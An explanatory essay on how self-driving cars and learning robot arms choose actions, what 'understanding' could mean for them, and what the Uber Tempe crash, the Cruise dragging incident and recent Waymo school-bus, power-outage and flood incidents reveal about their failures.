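# Competence without understanding in self-driving cars and robots, and what their failures show about machine cognition

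## How self-driving cars and robot arms choose their actions, and what understanding could mean

Self-driving cars and learning robot arms turn sensor readings into movement without a human operator. They often work very well in familiar conditions, but they also make mistakes that an attentive person would not. Cars have driven into floodwater, and robot arms have reached for a bottle after someone took it away. Engineers, cognitive scientists and philosophers disagree about what these failures show. Some conclude that the machines do not understand what they are doing. Others think the machines lack the right kind of body or an internal model of the world, and still others think the engineering is unfinished.

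Much of this disagreement depends on how a car or robot arm chooses its next movement. Engineers use the term "policy" for the function that takes in what the machine senses and outputs what it does next. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with internal numbers called weights. Developers don't set the weights by hand. A training procedure adjusts them in small steps until the network's outputs are close to the ones the developers want.

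### One moment of driving

Suppose a driverless car on a city street approaches a delivery van stopped half in its lane, with a cyclist riding between the car and the van. For more than two decades, most developers handled such scenes with a modular pipeline, a chain of separate programs. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes each program in the chain.

Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance by bouncing laser light off things) record the street. A localization program compares the readings with a detailed stored map to work out where the car is. Perception software then turns the readings into a list of objects with their positions and speeds, such as a stationary van and a moving cyclist. Prediction software extends each object's path several seconds into the future and gives a high probability that the cyclist will swing out around the van.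 Planning software picks a path and speed that keep the car clear of the predicted paths, here by slowing down and staying behind the cyclist. Control software converts the plan into braking and steering. The process then repeats with new readings.

Engineers like this design because they can inspect each step. If the car passes too close to the cyclist, they can check whether perception missed her or prediction got her path wrong, and fix only that program. Problems arise where one program passes its results to the next. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a perception program may score well on detection measures that matter little for planning, and that the planner works from a summary that has already lost some of what the sensors recorded. Nebot and Berrio Perez note that engineers can also spend years writing extra rules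 for rare situations that human drivers handle without much thought, and there is practically no end to such situations.

An end-to-end system replaces the hand-designed hand-offs with learning. In the simplest version, one network takes camera images and outputs steering and speed. PilotNet, a 2016 network, steered a real car this way from a front camera. If such a network slows the car behind a cyclist nearing a parked van, it does so because human drivers slowed in similar scenes in its training data, not because a programmer wrote a rule that cyclists swing out around parked vans. Most newer systems output a trajectory, which is a path for the next few seconds, instead of direct commands to the wheels. One practical reason, according to Guan and colleagues, is that another program can check a trajectory for collisions before the car follows it.

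The term "end-to-end" is now used loosely, though. Many systems with that label still contain object lists, maps and safety filters, but training adjusts their parts together to improve the final driving decision. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, the robotaxi company, says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that the term describes how a system is trained and doesn't specify its architecture. During training, an error signal runs backward from the driving decision through every part of the network, so the part that detects the cyclist learns to pass on whatever helps the part that plans.

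The systems in use in 2026 combine these ideas. Tesla's is the closest to a single network. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of its driving software, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with one network that takes camera input and controls the vehicle.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three large components that are trained together. A "sensor fusion encoder" merges camera, lidar and radar readings for fast reactions. A vision-language model (VLM), a network trained on images and text, helps with rare and complicated scenes. Waymo built it with Google's Gemini. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire but the lanes around it may be clear. Geometry alone would let the car drive past, but the VLM can supply a signal that prompts it to turn around or take another route. Both components feed a "world decoder",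 which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory. A separate onboard validation layer then checks that trajectory. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) presents the same three-part design.

NVIDIA, which supplies driving technology to Mercedes-Benz among others, keeps more of the old approach. It runs an end-to-end policy alongside a classical rule-based system, and an evaluator hands control to the classical system when confidence in the learned policy drops. NVIDIA also publishes a family of driving models called Alpamayo. *Training Cars to Reason* describes one that takes in two seconds of video from each of four cameras, along with text commands and the car's recent motion, and produces a written chain of reasoning and 6.4 seconds of future trajectory. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA unveils Alpamayo family to advance safe, reasoning-based autonomous driving* explains that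 developers use these models to train smaller networks, a process called distillation, rather than to drive the car directly. Waymo does the same with its own largest models, which are too big to run on a vehicle. A large model's ability to reason about a burning car therefore helps on the road only to the extent that the smaller network has retained it.

Developers still disagree about how much structure to keep. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that one undivided model is easy to start with but "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. He worries about delay, inaccurate positions, and the difficulty of proving a black box safe. Tesla and the British company Wayve are betting that simple designs will win as data and computing power grow, though Wayve's published diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system".

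### One second of a robot arm

Robot arms have gone through a similar change. Many research systems now run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers usually start with a vision-language model (VLM), which has already learned to connect words with pictures from web data, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), an early and influential VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, was trained on more than 10,000 hours of such recordings.

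Its successor of April 2026, which Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, describe in detail, shows what happens in one cycle. Say the task is to clean the kitchen and the current step is "open the fridge door". The model receives:

- images from a front camera and a camera on each wrist, plus a rear camera on some robots, with up to six earlier frames from each;
- the angles of the robot's joints;
- the text of the task and of the current step;
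- in some runs, generated pictures of how the scene should look when the step is done.

A VLM with about 4 billion weights processes all this. A smaller network, the action expert, takes the VLM's internal activity as input and produces 50 successive movement commands at once, enough for one second of motion on most of the company's robots. The arm carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, then the model produces another batch from new images.

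Engineers call such a batch an action chunk. They use chunks because large models are slow, and *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) explains that a chunk lets one pass through the model cover many control steps. The drawback is that the arm then moves for a third to half of a second based only on its last observation.

The commands are sets of numbers. In the setup of *RoboQuest* (2026), which uses an earlier model from the same company, each command has twelve: six for the change in the hand's position and orientation, one for the gripper, three for the speed of the robot's wheeled base and two for its torso. None of the twelve identifies the door. Engineers can look up the "cyclist" label in a modular car's records, but this model's representation of the door, if it has one, is in the network's internal activity, where it is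 much harder to find.

Producing a chunk takes one more trick. A person might pick up a mug by the handle or by the rim, and a network that averaged the two would close its gripper on neither. Many VLAs therefore use flow matching, a method that turns random noise into one definite movement. During training, the procedure blends a demonstrated chunk $A$ with noise $\epsilon$ to give

$$A^{\tau} = (1-\tau)\,\epsilon + \tau A, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1,$$

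and the network learns to output the direction $A - \epsilon$ that leads from the noise to the demonstration. In use it starts from pure noise and follows its own predicted directions for a few steps: ten in π0, five in π0.7, and four in *ScaleVLA* (2026), a model of November 2026 with 552 billion weights. The models have grown about a hundredfold, but each of them learns its movements in large part by reproducing recorded ones.

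### What imitation rewards

Engineers call this imitation learning, or behavior cloning. Ai and colleagues write the objective as

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log \pi_{\theta}(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t)\big].$$

Here $D$ is the collection of recordings, $o_{t-T:t}$ is the recent images and joint readings, $C_t$ is the instruction and anything else in the prompt, $a_{t:t+H}$ is the demonstrator's movements, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with weights $\theta$. Training adjusts the weights to maximize the probability that the policy assigns to what the demonstrator did, given the observation and the instruction. Flow matching optimizes an approximation to this quantity. The same formula applies to a car, with a human driver as the demonstrator.

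The formula includes the demonstrator's actions but not the reasons for them. Suppose a thousand recorded moments show a driver stopping at a red light, each time with a car ahead that has its brake lights on. One policy responds to the traffic light and another responds only to the brake lights. Both give stopping a probability of 0.99, so both score $\log 0.99$, about −0.01 per moment, and the objective ranks them equally. Yet on an empty road, the brake-light policy would run the red light.

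Suppose now that the road ahead is empty in ten of the thousand moments. In those ten, the brake-light policy gives stopping a probability of only 0.01, which scores about −4.6 each time and lowers its average to roughly −0.056. Training now favors the policy that responds to the traffic light. The objective rewards the use of any cue as long as it predicts the action in the recordings. Researchers call a cue like the brake lights a shortcut, because it predicts the right action in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. Varied data can stop a policy from relying on a shortcut if it includes cases where the shortcut and the real reason for the action indicate different actions.

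Real driving networks also use shortcuts. A car that is moving slowly now will probably still be moving slowly half a second later, so its current motion predicts the human driver's next action fairly well. Guan and colleagues warn that a jointly trained network may rely too heavily on the car's own state or on route signals, and too little on what the cameras show. A common method called "open-loop" testing can hide this problem. Researchers compare the network's planned path with the path a human took in a recording, so the network's decisions never affect what it sees next. A policy that mostly continues the current motion can do well on such a test.

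Ai and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with their pictures of the desired scene. The model trained much faster with the pictures, because finding the movement that leads from one image to another is easier than working out what to do. They therefore included pictures in only a quarter of the training examples. They also trained the model on recordings of poor and failed attempts. Because the model learns by imitation, they labeled those attempts with quality scores and marked the mistakes. At run time, the prompt specified quality 5 out of 5 and no mistakes.

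Imitation is often only the first stage of training. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a second stage for driving, reinforcement learning, in which the policy acts, mostly in simulation, and is scored on safety and smoothness rather than resemblance to a human. Waymo trains its driver partly this way, and *π∗0.6* (2025) applies learning from a robot's own experience to a VLA. The machine is then no longer limited to the skill of its human demonstrators. But as in imitation, the score depends on what the machine does and how that turns out, regardless of which cues it used.

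### Distribution shift and the long tail

Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the conditions a system was trained in and the conditions it is used in. A driver from Ohio who rents a car in Sydney faces a similar change, because traffic there keeps to the other side of the road and the habit of looking left first becomes dangerous. Tesla adapted version 13 of its driving software for Australia and New Zealand. The software can drive there, but Nebot and Berrio Perez report that it is inconsistent about getting into the correct lane early for turns, particularly in countries that drive on the left.

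A policy can also cause its own distribution shift. Human demonstrators mostly stay in the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of a car that has drifted toward the curb. If the learned policy lets the car drift a little, the situation is rare in its training data, so it chooses worse actions and the car drifts further. Guan and colleagues describe how such errors compound until the car leaves its route or hits something. The same problem occurs in robots. Black and colleagues observe that clean demonstrations do not teach recovery because they contain hardly any mistakes. They therefore trained first on a broad, messy collection that included corrections, and then on polished examples.

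The long tail consists of situations that are each rare but together common. Most drivers never meet a sofa in the fast lane, but there are also loose horses, fallen signs, weddings that spill into the street and thousands of other oddities. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd situation, and each turns up once in 100 million miles. A car will then meet one about every 10,000 miles, which is less than a year of driving for many people. Tsui reports that Waymo's driverless cars had covered 170 million miles by the end of 2025. A fleet with that mileage would have met each kind only once or twice on average, which gives it very little to learn from. Human drivers are poor teachers here as well, because they too respond inconsistently to things they have never seen.

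Developers try to fill the gap with simulation. Waymo (2026) generates artificial camera and lidar data for events that it could hardly record in large numbers, such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. This helps with the unusual events that a person or a program has thought of.

### Three meanings of understanding

When we say that a person copes with the sofa because they understand what is going on, "understand" can mean at least three different things. We can separate these meanings with the example of an ambulance siren.

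Sometimes people use "understanding" to mean flexible success in new situations. For example, a driver who hears a siren on a narrow bridge with no room to pull over drives to the far end and makes way there. Robotics researchers often have this sense in mind. *A Survey* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes progress toward "contextual understanding" in robots that can switch between tasks on a spoken command while avoiding obstacles. Physical Intelligence looks for a more demanding ability, recombining old skills to do a new task. Its paper *π0.7* (2026) describes asking a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. The robot made a few false starts and did part of the job. It did much better with step-by-step spoken coaching. In this sense, understanding comes in degrees, and researchers measure it by varying the situation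 and counting successes.

Others use "understanding" to mean causal and conceptual knowledge. A driver who understands a siren knows that it comes from a vehicle, that the vehicle is probably approaching even if a building hides it, and that the vehicle will need the space the driver's car now occupies. Such knowledge helps answer "what if" questions, including questions about things that have never happened. NVIDIA appeals to this sense when it says, as GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Alpamayo family of open AI models for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports, that handling the long tail of rare driving situations requires models that can reason about cause and effect. A network might pull over for every siren without this knowledge, because it has heard thousands, while a nervous learner might know what a siren means and still freeze. A model's written reasoning does not establish whether it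 has this knowledge either. NVIDIA says that its newer model's reasoning lets developers connect what the model observed with the action it selected, but Guan and colleagues list a mismatch between explanation and action among the known risks of models that reason in language.

In a third sense, to understand something is to grasp its meaning or purpose. The driver knows that people should make way for a siren because someone may be dying and minutes count. Version 14 of Tesla's software takes in sound and can detect sirens. A driving test can show whether the car makes way for them, but it may not show whether anything in the system grasps why it should.

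Drawing on all three, a working definition of understanding can be using knowledge of objects, causes and purposes to act suitably in situations unlike those in training. Under this definition, behavior is the main evidence of understanding, but philosophers who tie understanding to experience or to a living body would require more.

The best-known phrase for skill without such a grasp is "competence without comprehension", from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009), he drew the idea from Darwin and from Alan Turing, who showed that a machine can do arithmetic perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is. He illustrated it with the cuckoo chick, which gets more food by pushing its host's eggs out of the nest but has no idea why this works. In his view, comprehension is itself built out of competences.

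## Two crashes reconstructed: Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

On March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. On October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The taxi then dragged her about 20 feet, and she survived with severe injuries. Neither company runs these cars any more. Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit in December 2020, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

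The two crashes have a fuller public record than later incidents, such as those involving Waymo's taxis at floods and school buses. Both cars had modular pipelines, so investigators could read the labels and predicted paths in the cars' logs. The main source for the Uber crash in Tempe is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The main source for the Cruise crash in San Francisco is the outside investigation that Cruise (2024) published, a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel with a technical annex by the engineering firm Exponent.

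Cruise hired both firms, and the public copy of the annex has many blank passages. Stanford CIS (2024), a center at Stanford's law school, points out that Exponent has a reputation for working with defendants. The annex's timings come from the car's own data, but its opinions about what anyone could have avoided should be read with more caution.

### Tempe: one person, several labels

Uber's car was a modified Volvo SUV with a lidar on the roof, eight radars and a set of cameras. Just before 10 p.m. it was driving itself at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane of a dry, lit road. Herzberg was crossing from the left, where there was no crosswalk. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away, and the sensors went on detecting her until the end. This is how the software labeled her, and where it expected her to go:

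| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between staying still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
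| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical companion to the main report, explains where these predictions came from. The software gave each object one of four labels: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". Most labels came with a goal. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of traveling along that lane. The software generated possible paths from the goal and the object's tracking history, meaning the places where it had detected the object before. If one crossed the car's own path, the car would slow down or steer away.

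When the label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history. A person walking at an ordinary pace covers four or five feet in a second, so two positions a second apart would have shown something moving sideways toward the car's lane. But after each change of label the software had only one position, which gives no direction or speed, so it predicted that the object would stay where it was. When a label lasted long enough for a little history to build up, the goal produced a different error, because vehicles and bicycles in the left lane normally travel along it. In both cases the software predicted that Herzberg would stay out of the car's path, either by staying still or by moving parallel to the car.

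The software assigned no goal to objects labeled "other". It treated them as static and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. At 1.5 seconds before impact, with Herzberg partly in its lane, the car planned to pass to the right of what it had classified as a stationary unknown object, while she was walking to the right.

The correct label would have helped only partly. The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, because Uber's designers had not provided for people crossing in the middle of a block. If it had continuously labeled Herzberg a pedestrian, it could still have used her observed movement to predict a path across the road, but it never labeled her a pedestrian at all. The NTSB doesn't fully explain why. In one passage of its report, it attributes both the wrong label and the wrong path to the missing crosswalk. In another, it says the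 software could identify such pedestrians but didn't assign them the goal of crossing.

### The one-second delay

The software registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when it placed the "bicycle" in the car's lane and could no longer steer around it. It then withheld braking for one second, a pause Uber called action suppression. The pause began whenever avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s², about 0.7 g, or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. Uber was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, although no alert sounded when it began.

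When the pause ended, the software determined that even the hardest braking it was allowed to use could not prevent the collision. In that case, it was designed to sound a warning and slow gently rather than brake hard to soften the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had lost a few miles per hour, mainly because it was slowing for a planned right turn.

The recorded speeds allow a rough calculation of the delay's effect. When the pause began, the car was about 73 feet from the point of impact, and constant braking at 7 m/s² from there would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. The earlier mistakes mattered more, because steady braking from 350 feet away at less than 2 m/s², roughly what a driver uses for a red light, would have stopped the car before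 it reached her.

### The operator and the company

Uber relied on a human operator to make up for the software's limits. She was supposed to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and video shows her looking down toward where she had put it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before impact, looked up about one second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond in time.

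The agency named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also noted that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, particularly when failures are rare. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. In the autumn of 2017 it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and supervisors rarely watched the videos of the operators. The agency also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, as a contributing factor.

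Uber had also set the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two sets of radar could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to rank two competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided the collision in 17, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a British research center repeated the scene with a real car and a dummy and found that the standard system either avoided the dummy or slowed the car significantly.

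The operator bore most of the legal consequences. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with the family (Ryan et al., 2024, *What's my role?*). *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) uses the case to show how the employee at the wheel can be held liable despite alleged flaws in the company's technology.

Much of what went wrong in the software came from what its designers had left out. Uber trained its operators to expect pedestrians to cross mid-block, operators told investigators that they met such pedestrians, and the company's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Yet the designers did not include crossing mid-block among the goals the software could assign to a pedestrian. They also chose to discard an object's tracking history whenever its label changed, and not to have the car brake when braking could only reduce the harm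 from a crash. The car carried out all these choices as designed and reported no sensor or system failure.

The wrong labels are a different kind of error, because no engineer wrote a rule that a woman pushing a bicycle is a vehicle. The perception software had readings from several sensors but failed to identify correctly what was on the road. The prediction software also failed to use the fact that the "vehicle", the "other" and the "bicycle" were one object moving steadily in one direction, but that failure follows directly from the design, which discarded the positions that would have shown this.

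Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's history when the label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing mid-block, and no longer delayed emergency braking. When the company ran the sensor data from the crash through the new version, the software labeled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and started to brake more than four seconds before it. Uber ran this test itself, on a case its engineers already knew well. The result is good evidence that they could repair this failure, but little evidence of how the new version would have handled another unexpected situation.

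### San Francisco: the first impacts

The Cruise car was a modified Chevrolet Bolt with nobody inside. At 9:29 p.m. it was waiting at a red light in the right-hand lane, next to a Nissan with a human driver. The light turned green and both cars set off. A woman then entered the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking, carried her on its hood and roof for 1.7 seconds, and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. She landed 21.5 feet in front of the Cruise car, which hit her 0.78 seconds later at 18.6 mph. The Nissan's driver fled.

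The Cruise software had labeled the woman correctly and tracked her for more than half a minute. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, her predicted path and the Nissan's were already consistent with a collision. According to Exponent, however, the planning software checked these paths only for conflicts with the Cruise car's own route. It did not check whether two other road users might hit each other, so it had no basis for predicting that one of them would end up in the Cruise car's lane.

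Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, pieced the published timelines together in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). The car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph during the 2.6 seconds that the woman spent crossing its lane. A learned model predicted that she would be gone by the time the car arrived. California's traffic rules require drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. After the Nissan hit her, the software lost track of her about two seconds before the car hit her too, and it classified her correctly only intermittently until 0.3 seconds before that impact. The car finally braked because it detected "occupied space", meaning something unidentified directly ahead.

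Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, since people take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. It also calculated that the car would have stopped in time if it had commanded full braking the moment she landed in its lane. Koopman gives this second finding more weight, because the industry advertises reactions faster than a human's, and adds that slowing down earlier would have left more room. Since an attentive person might also have hit her, the collision is weak evidence that the machine lacks something people have, and the car's next movement is much stronger evidence.

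### Why the car moved again

The Cruise car stopped 1.78 seconds after it hit the woman, with her underneath. Less than a tenth of a second later, it drove forward, which Exponent traces to a chain of errors.

After the impact, the car's collision software used the most recent tracking data to determine which side of the vehicle had been hit. The woman was so close to the front of the car that its body blocked the lidar's view of all but one raised leg, which was bent out toward the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

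A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact triggered a milder response, in which the car pulls over to the edge of the outermost lane, out of traffic. The car was already in that lane, but its stored map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software did not classify the car's position as a valid place to stop. The car drove on toward another stopping place and reached 7.7 mph with the woman trapped beneath it.

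The car stopped because the pedestrian's body resisted its motion and made a wheel slip. The software registered a mismatch between the wheels, treated it as a vehicle fault and stopped the car after about 20 feet. Otherwise the maneuver could have continued for up to 100 feet.

Cruise's collision rules treated anything that was not a motor vehicle or other large object as a person, including objects the software could not identify. The car responded as if it had hit a person at its side, and its rules allowed it to drive on after that. Unlike in Tempe, a wrong label did not contribute to this second movement.

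Cruise's designers chose that rule. Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that they may have done so because the city had complained about robotaxis blocking traffic, although the published investigation gives no such reason. They also let the car move without waiting for the remote assistance staff who answer its questions. The car did ask these staff for guidance and was connected within five seconds, and one of them saw that it was already pulling over. The designers had not provided for a crash between two other road users, and Cruise employees called the scenario an "insane hypothetical" during the company's own analysis. Koopman replies that one car knocking a pedestrian into the path of another is quite foreseeable.

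The software also failed to infer a good deal from the information it had. It had lost track of a pedestrian right after another car hit her a few feet away. It had then struck something in its own lane, and a front wheel had gone over it. The left side camera captured the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but neither labeled nor tracked them, perhaps, Koopman suggests, because its training data had no pictures of legs sticking out from under a car. Then the wheel slipped. A person would have needed only one or two of these clues. Exponent, which largely excuses the first impact, writes that an alert driver would have known about the collision and would not have driven on without checking what had happened.

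Cruise did not point out the dragging when it first briefed its regulators, and California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later. The chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, as Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports.

### People who stop existing for the software

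In The Conversation, researchers who have designed self-driving cars at Nissan explained the Cruise case in terms of object persistence. Drivers who have hit someone may lose sight of the person, but they know the person has not disappeared, so they stop and look. Psychologists call this knowledge object permanence, and children start to show it as infants.

Neither car had a reliable equivalent. In Tempe the sensors detected Herzberg until the impact, but each time her label changed, the prediction software treated her as something that had just appeared. In San Francisco the software lost track of the woman and planned its next movement as though nobody was there.

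In most self-driving software, engineers set persistence, which is how long the software remembers an object it no longer detects. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a tracker, the program that remembers where detected objects were, which drops an object after the detector misses it nine times in a row. In the paper's example, the object is a stopped car on the road ahead, and five further misses lead to a crash.

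A very long memory would make the car brake for things that had left or had never been there. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) found both missed and false detections in Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. In one simulated run, Apollo lost a pedestrian for a few frames, planned a new path that ignored her, and detected her again too late to avoid hitting her. In another, it stopped for an obstacle that did not exist.

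Common tests of image classifiers can miss such lapses because they score each frame separately, as *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) explains. Using the Tempe crash as an example, the paper proposes requirements that cover a stretch of time, such as labeling an object correctly in at least four out of five frames. Uber's alternating labels would have failed that test. But the requirement applies only to objects the sensors can detect, so it does not cover a person hidden under the car.

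Uber's repair has the same limit, because keeping the history of an object whose label changes helps only while the software is still detecting something. The Cruise car needed some way to allow for people who may still be nearby after the tracker has dropped them, which Koopman recommends. A human driver handles both situations with the same piece of knowledge, but engineers would have to build a separate provision for each.

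## Driverless taxis at floods, closed roads and school buses, 2025 to 2026

Waymo's robotaxis are the most capable driverless cars in wide use. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the fleet at 4,488 cars and cites Waymo's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Yet between September 2025 and November 2026 these cars drove past school buses that were loading children, into floodwater, and into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. The public record includes no deaths or serious injuries from these events.

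The record of these incidents also includes much less technical detail than the investigations in Tempe and San Francisco produced. The main documents are recall filings. A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Waymo owns all its cars, so no customer has to bring one in for repair. The company changes the software, or restricts where the cars may drive, and describes the change on a short form. Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank in its filings on school buses, floods and work zones, although it explained the school bus fault under another heading.

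### Stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be about to cross. Other states have similar laws. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo taxi in Atlanta passed a stopped school bus. A news report of the incident prompted NHTSA to open a federal investigation that October, with a notice titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*.

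Waymo's engineers traced the behavior to a software release of August 20, 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, explains that the company had designed its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. The August release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, a car that was stopped or stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

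So the software had recognized the bus and had sensible rules for both school buses and priority vehicles, but it applied the wrong one. A driver who knows why the law exists would see no conflict, since a bus that is letting children off isn't waiting for anyone to get out of its way. The cars had been able to handle this before. The feature for priority vehicles was older than the August release and had not caused the problem until the predictions changed.

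Between November 5 and 17, 2025, Waymo sent out a correction that made staying stopped for a school bus take priority over making way. It filed the recall, covering 3,067 cars, on December 10 and linked the fault to 12 traffic citations dated between September 25 and November 14. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. But the Austin school district reported five more cases in November to NHTSA, after Waymo had told the district about software updates. The district eventually counted 19 cases since the start of the school year. In one, according to the district's letter quoted in The Robot Report, a car passed the bus "only moments after a student crossed in front of the vehicle".

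A later case in Austin had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the morning of January 12, 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with flashing lights and two extended stop arms. The car then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out.

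Here the car had done the right thing until a person gave it wrong information. The question suggests that the software was unsure about signals plainly visible in daylight, and the car moved off although its cameras had the stop arms in view. But five other vehicles passed the same bus, and their drivers presumably knew what a school bus was. Passing a school bus illegally is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that a driver, human or software, doesn't understand the situation.

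Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that a Waymo vehicle passed another school bus in Austin on March 25, again while children were boarding. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a repair worked. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished its software update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The query is not a finding that the update failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After* (2026) notes that the agency keeps the total number of incidents confidential and has not yet determined what caused the later ones. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

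In a different kind of event, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the child "suddenly entered the roadway" from behind an SUV, according to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet. The car was traveling at 17 mph and braked before the collision. According to the NTSB, it then stopped almost immediately, and a remote worker called 911 before directing it to the curb. Cruise's car, by contrast, had moved off on its own in less than a tenth of a second.

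### Dark traffic lights

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights at major intersections. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reports that Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Occasionally, though, a car sends a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time so many cars sent requests at once that the staff fell behind, and the cars waited in traffic for answers, some of them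 blocking other robotaxis. Stanford CIS comments that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately.

Waymo paused the service and had the cars pull over and park, then began an update that gives them information about regional power cuts so they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". A human driver who passes three dark signals in a row infers that the power is out in the area and expects the fourth to be dark too. With the update, the car receives that information from Waymo instead of inferring it from the signals. The company hasn't said how many requests the cars sent or how long they waited, so the 7,000 successful crossings can't be compared with a number of failures.

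### The flooded road in San Antonio

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed." The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away and that nobody was hurt.

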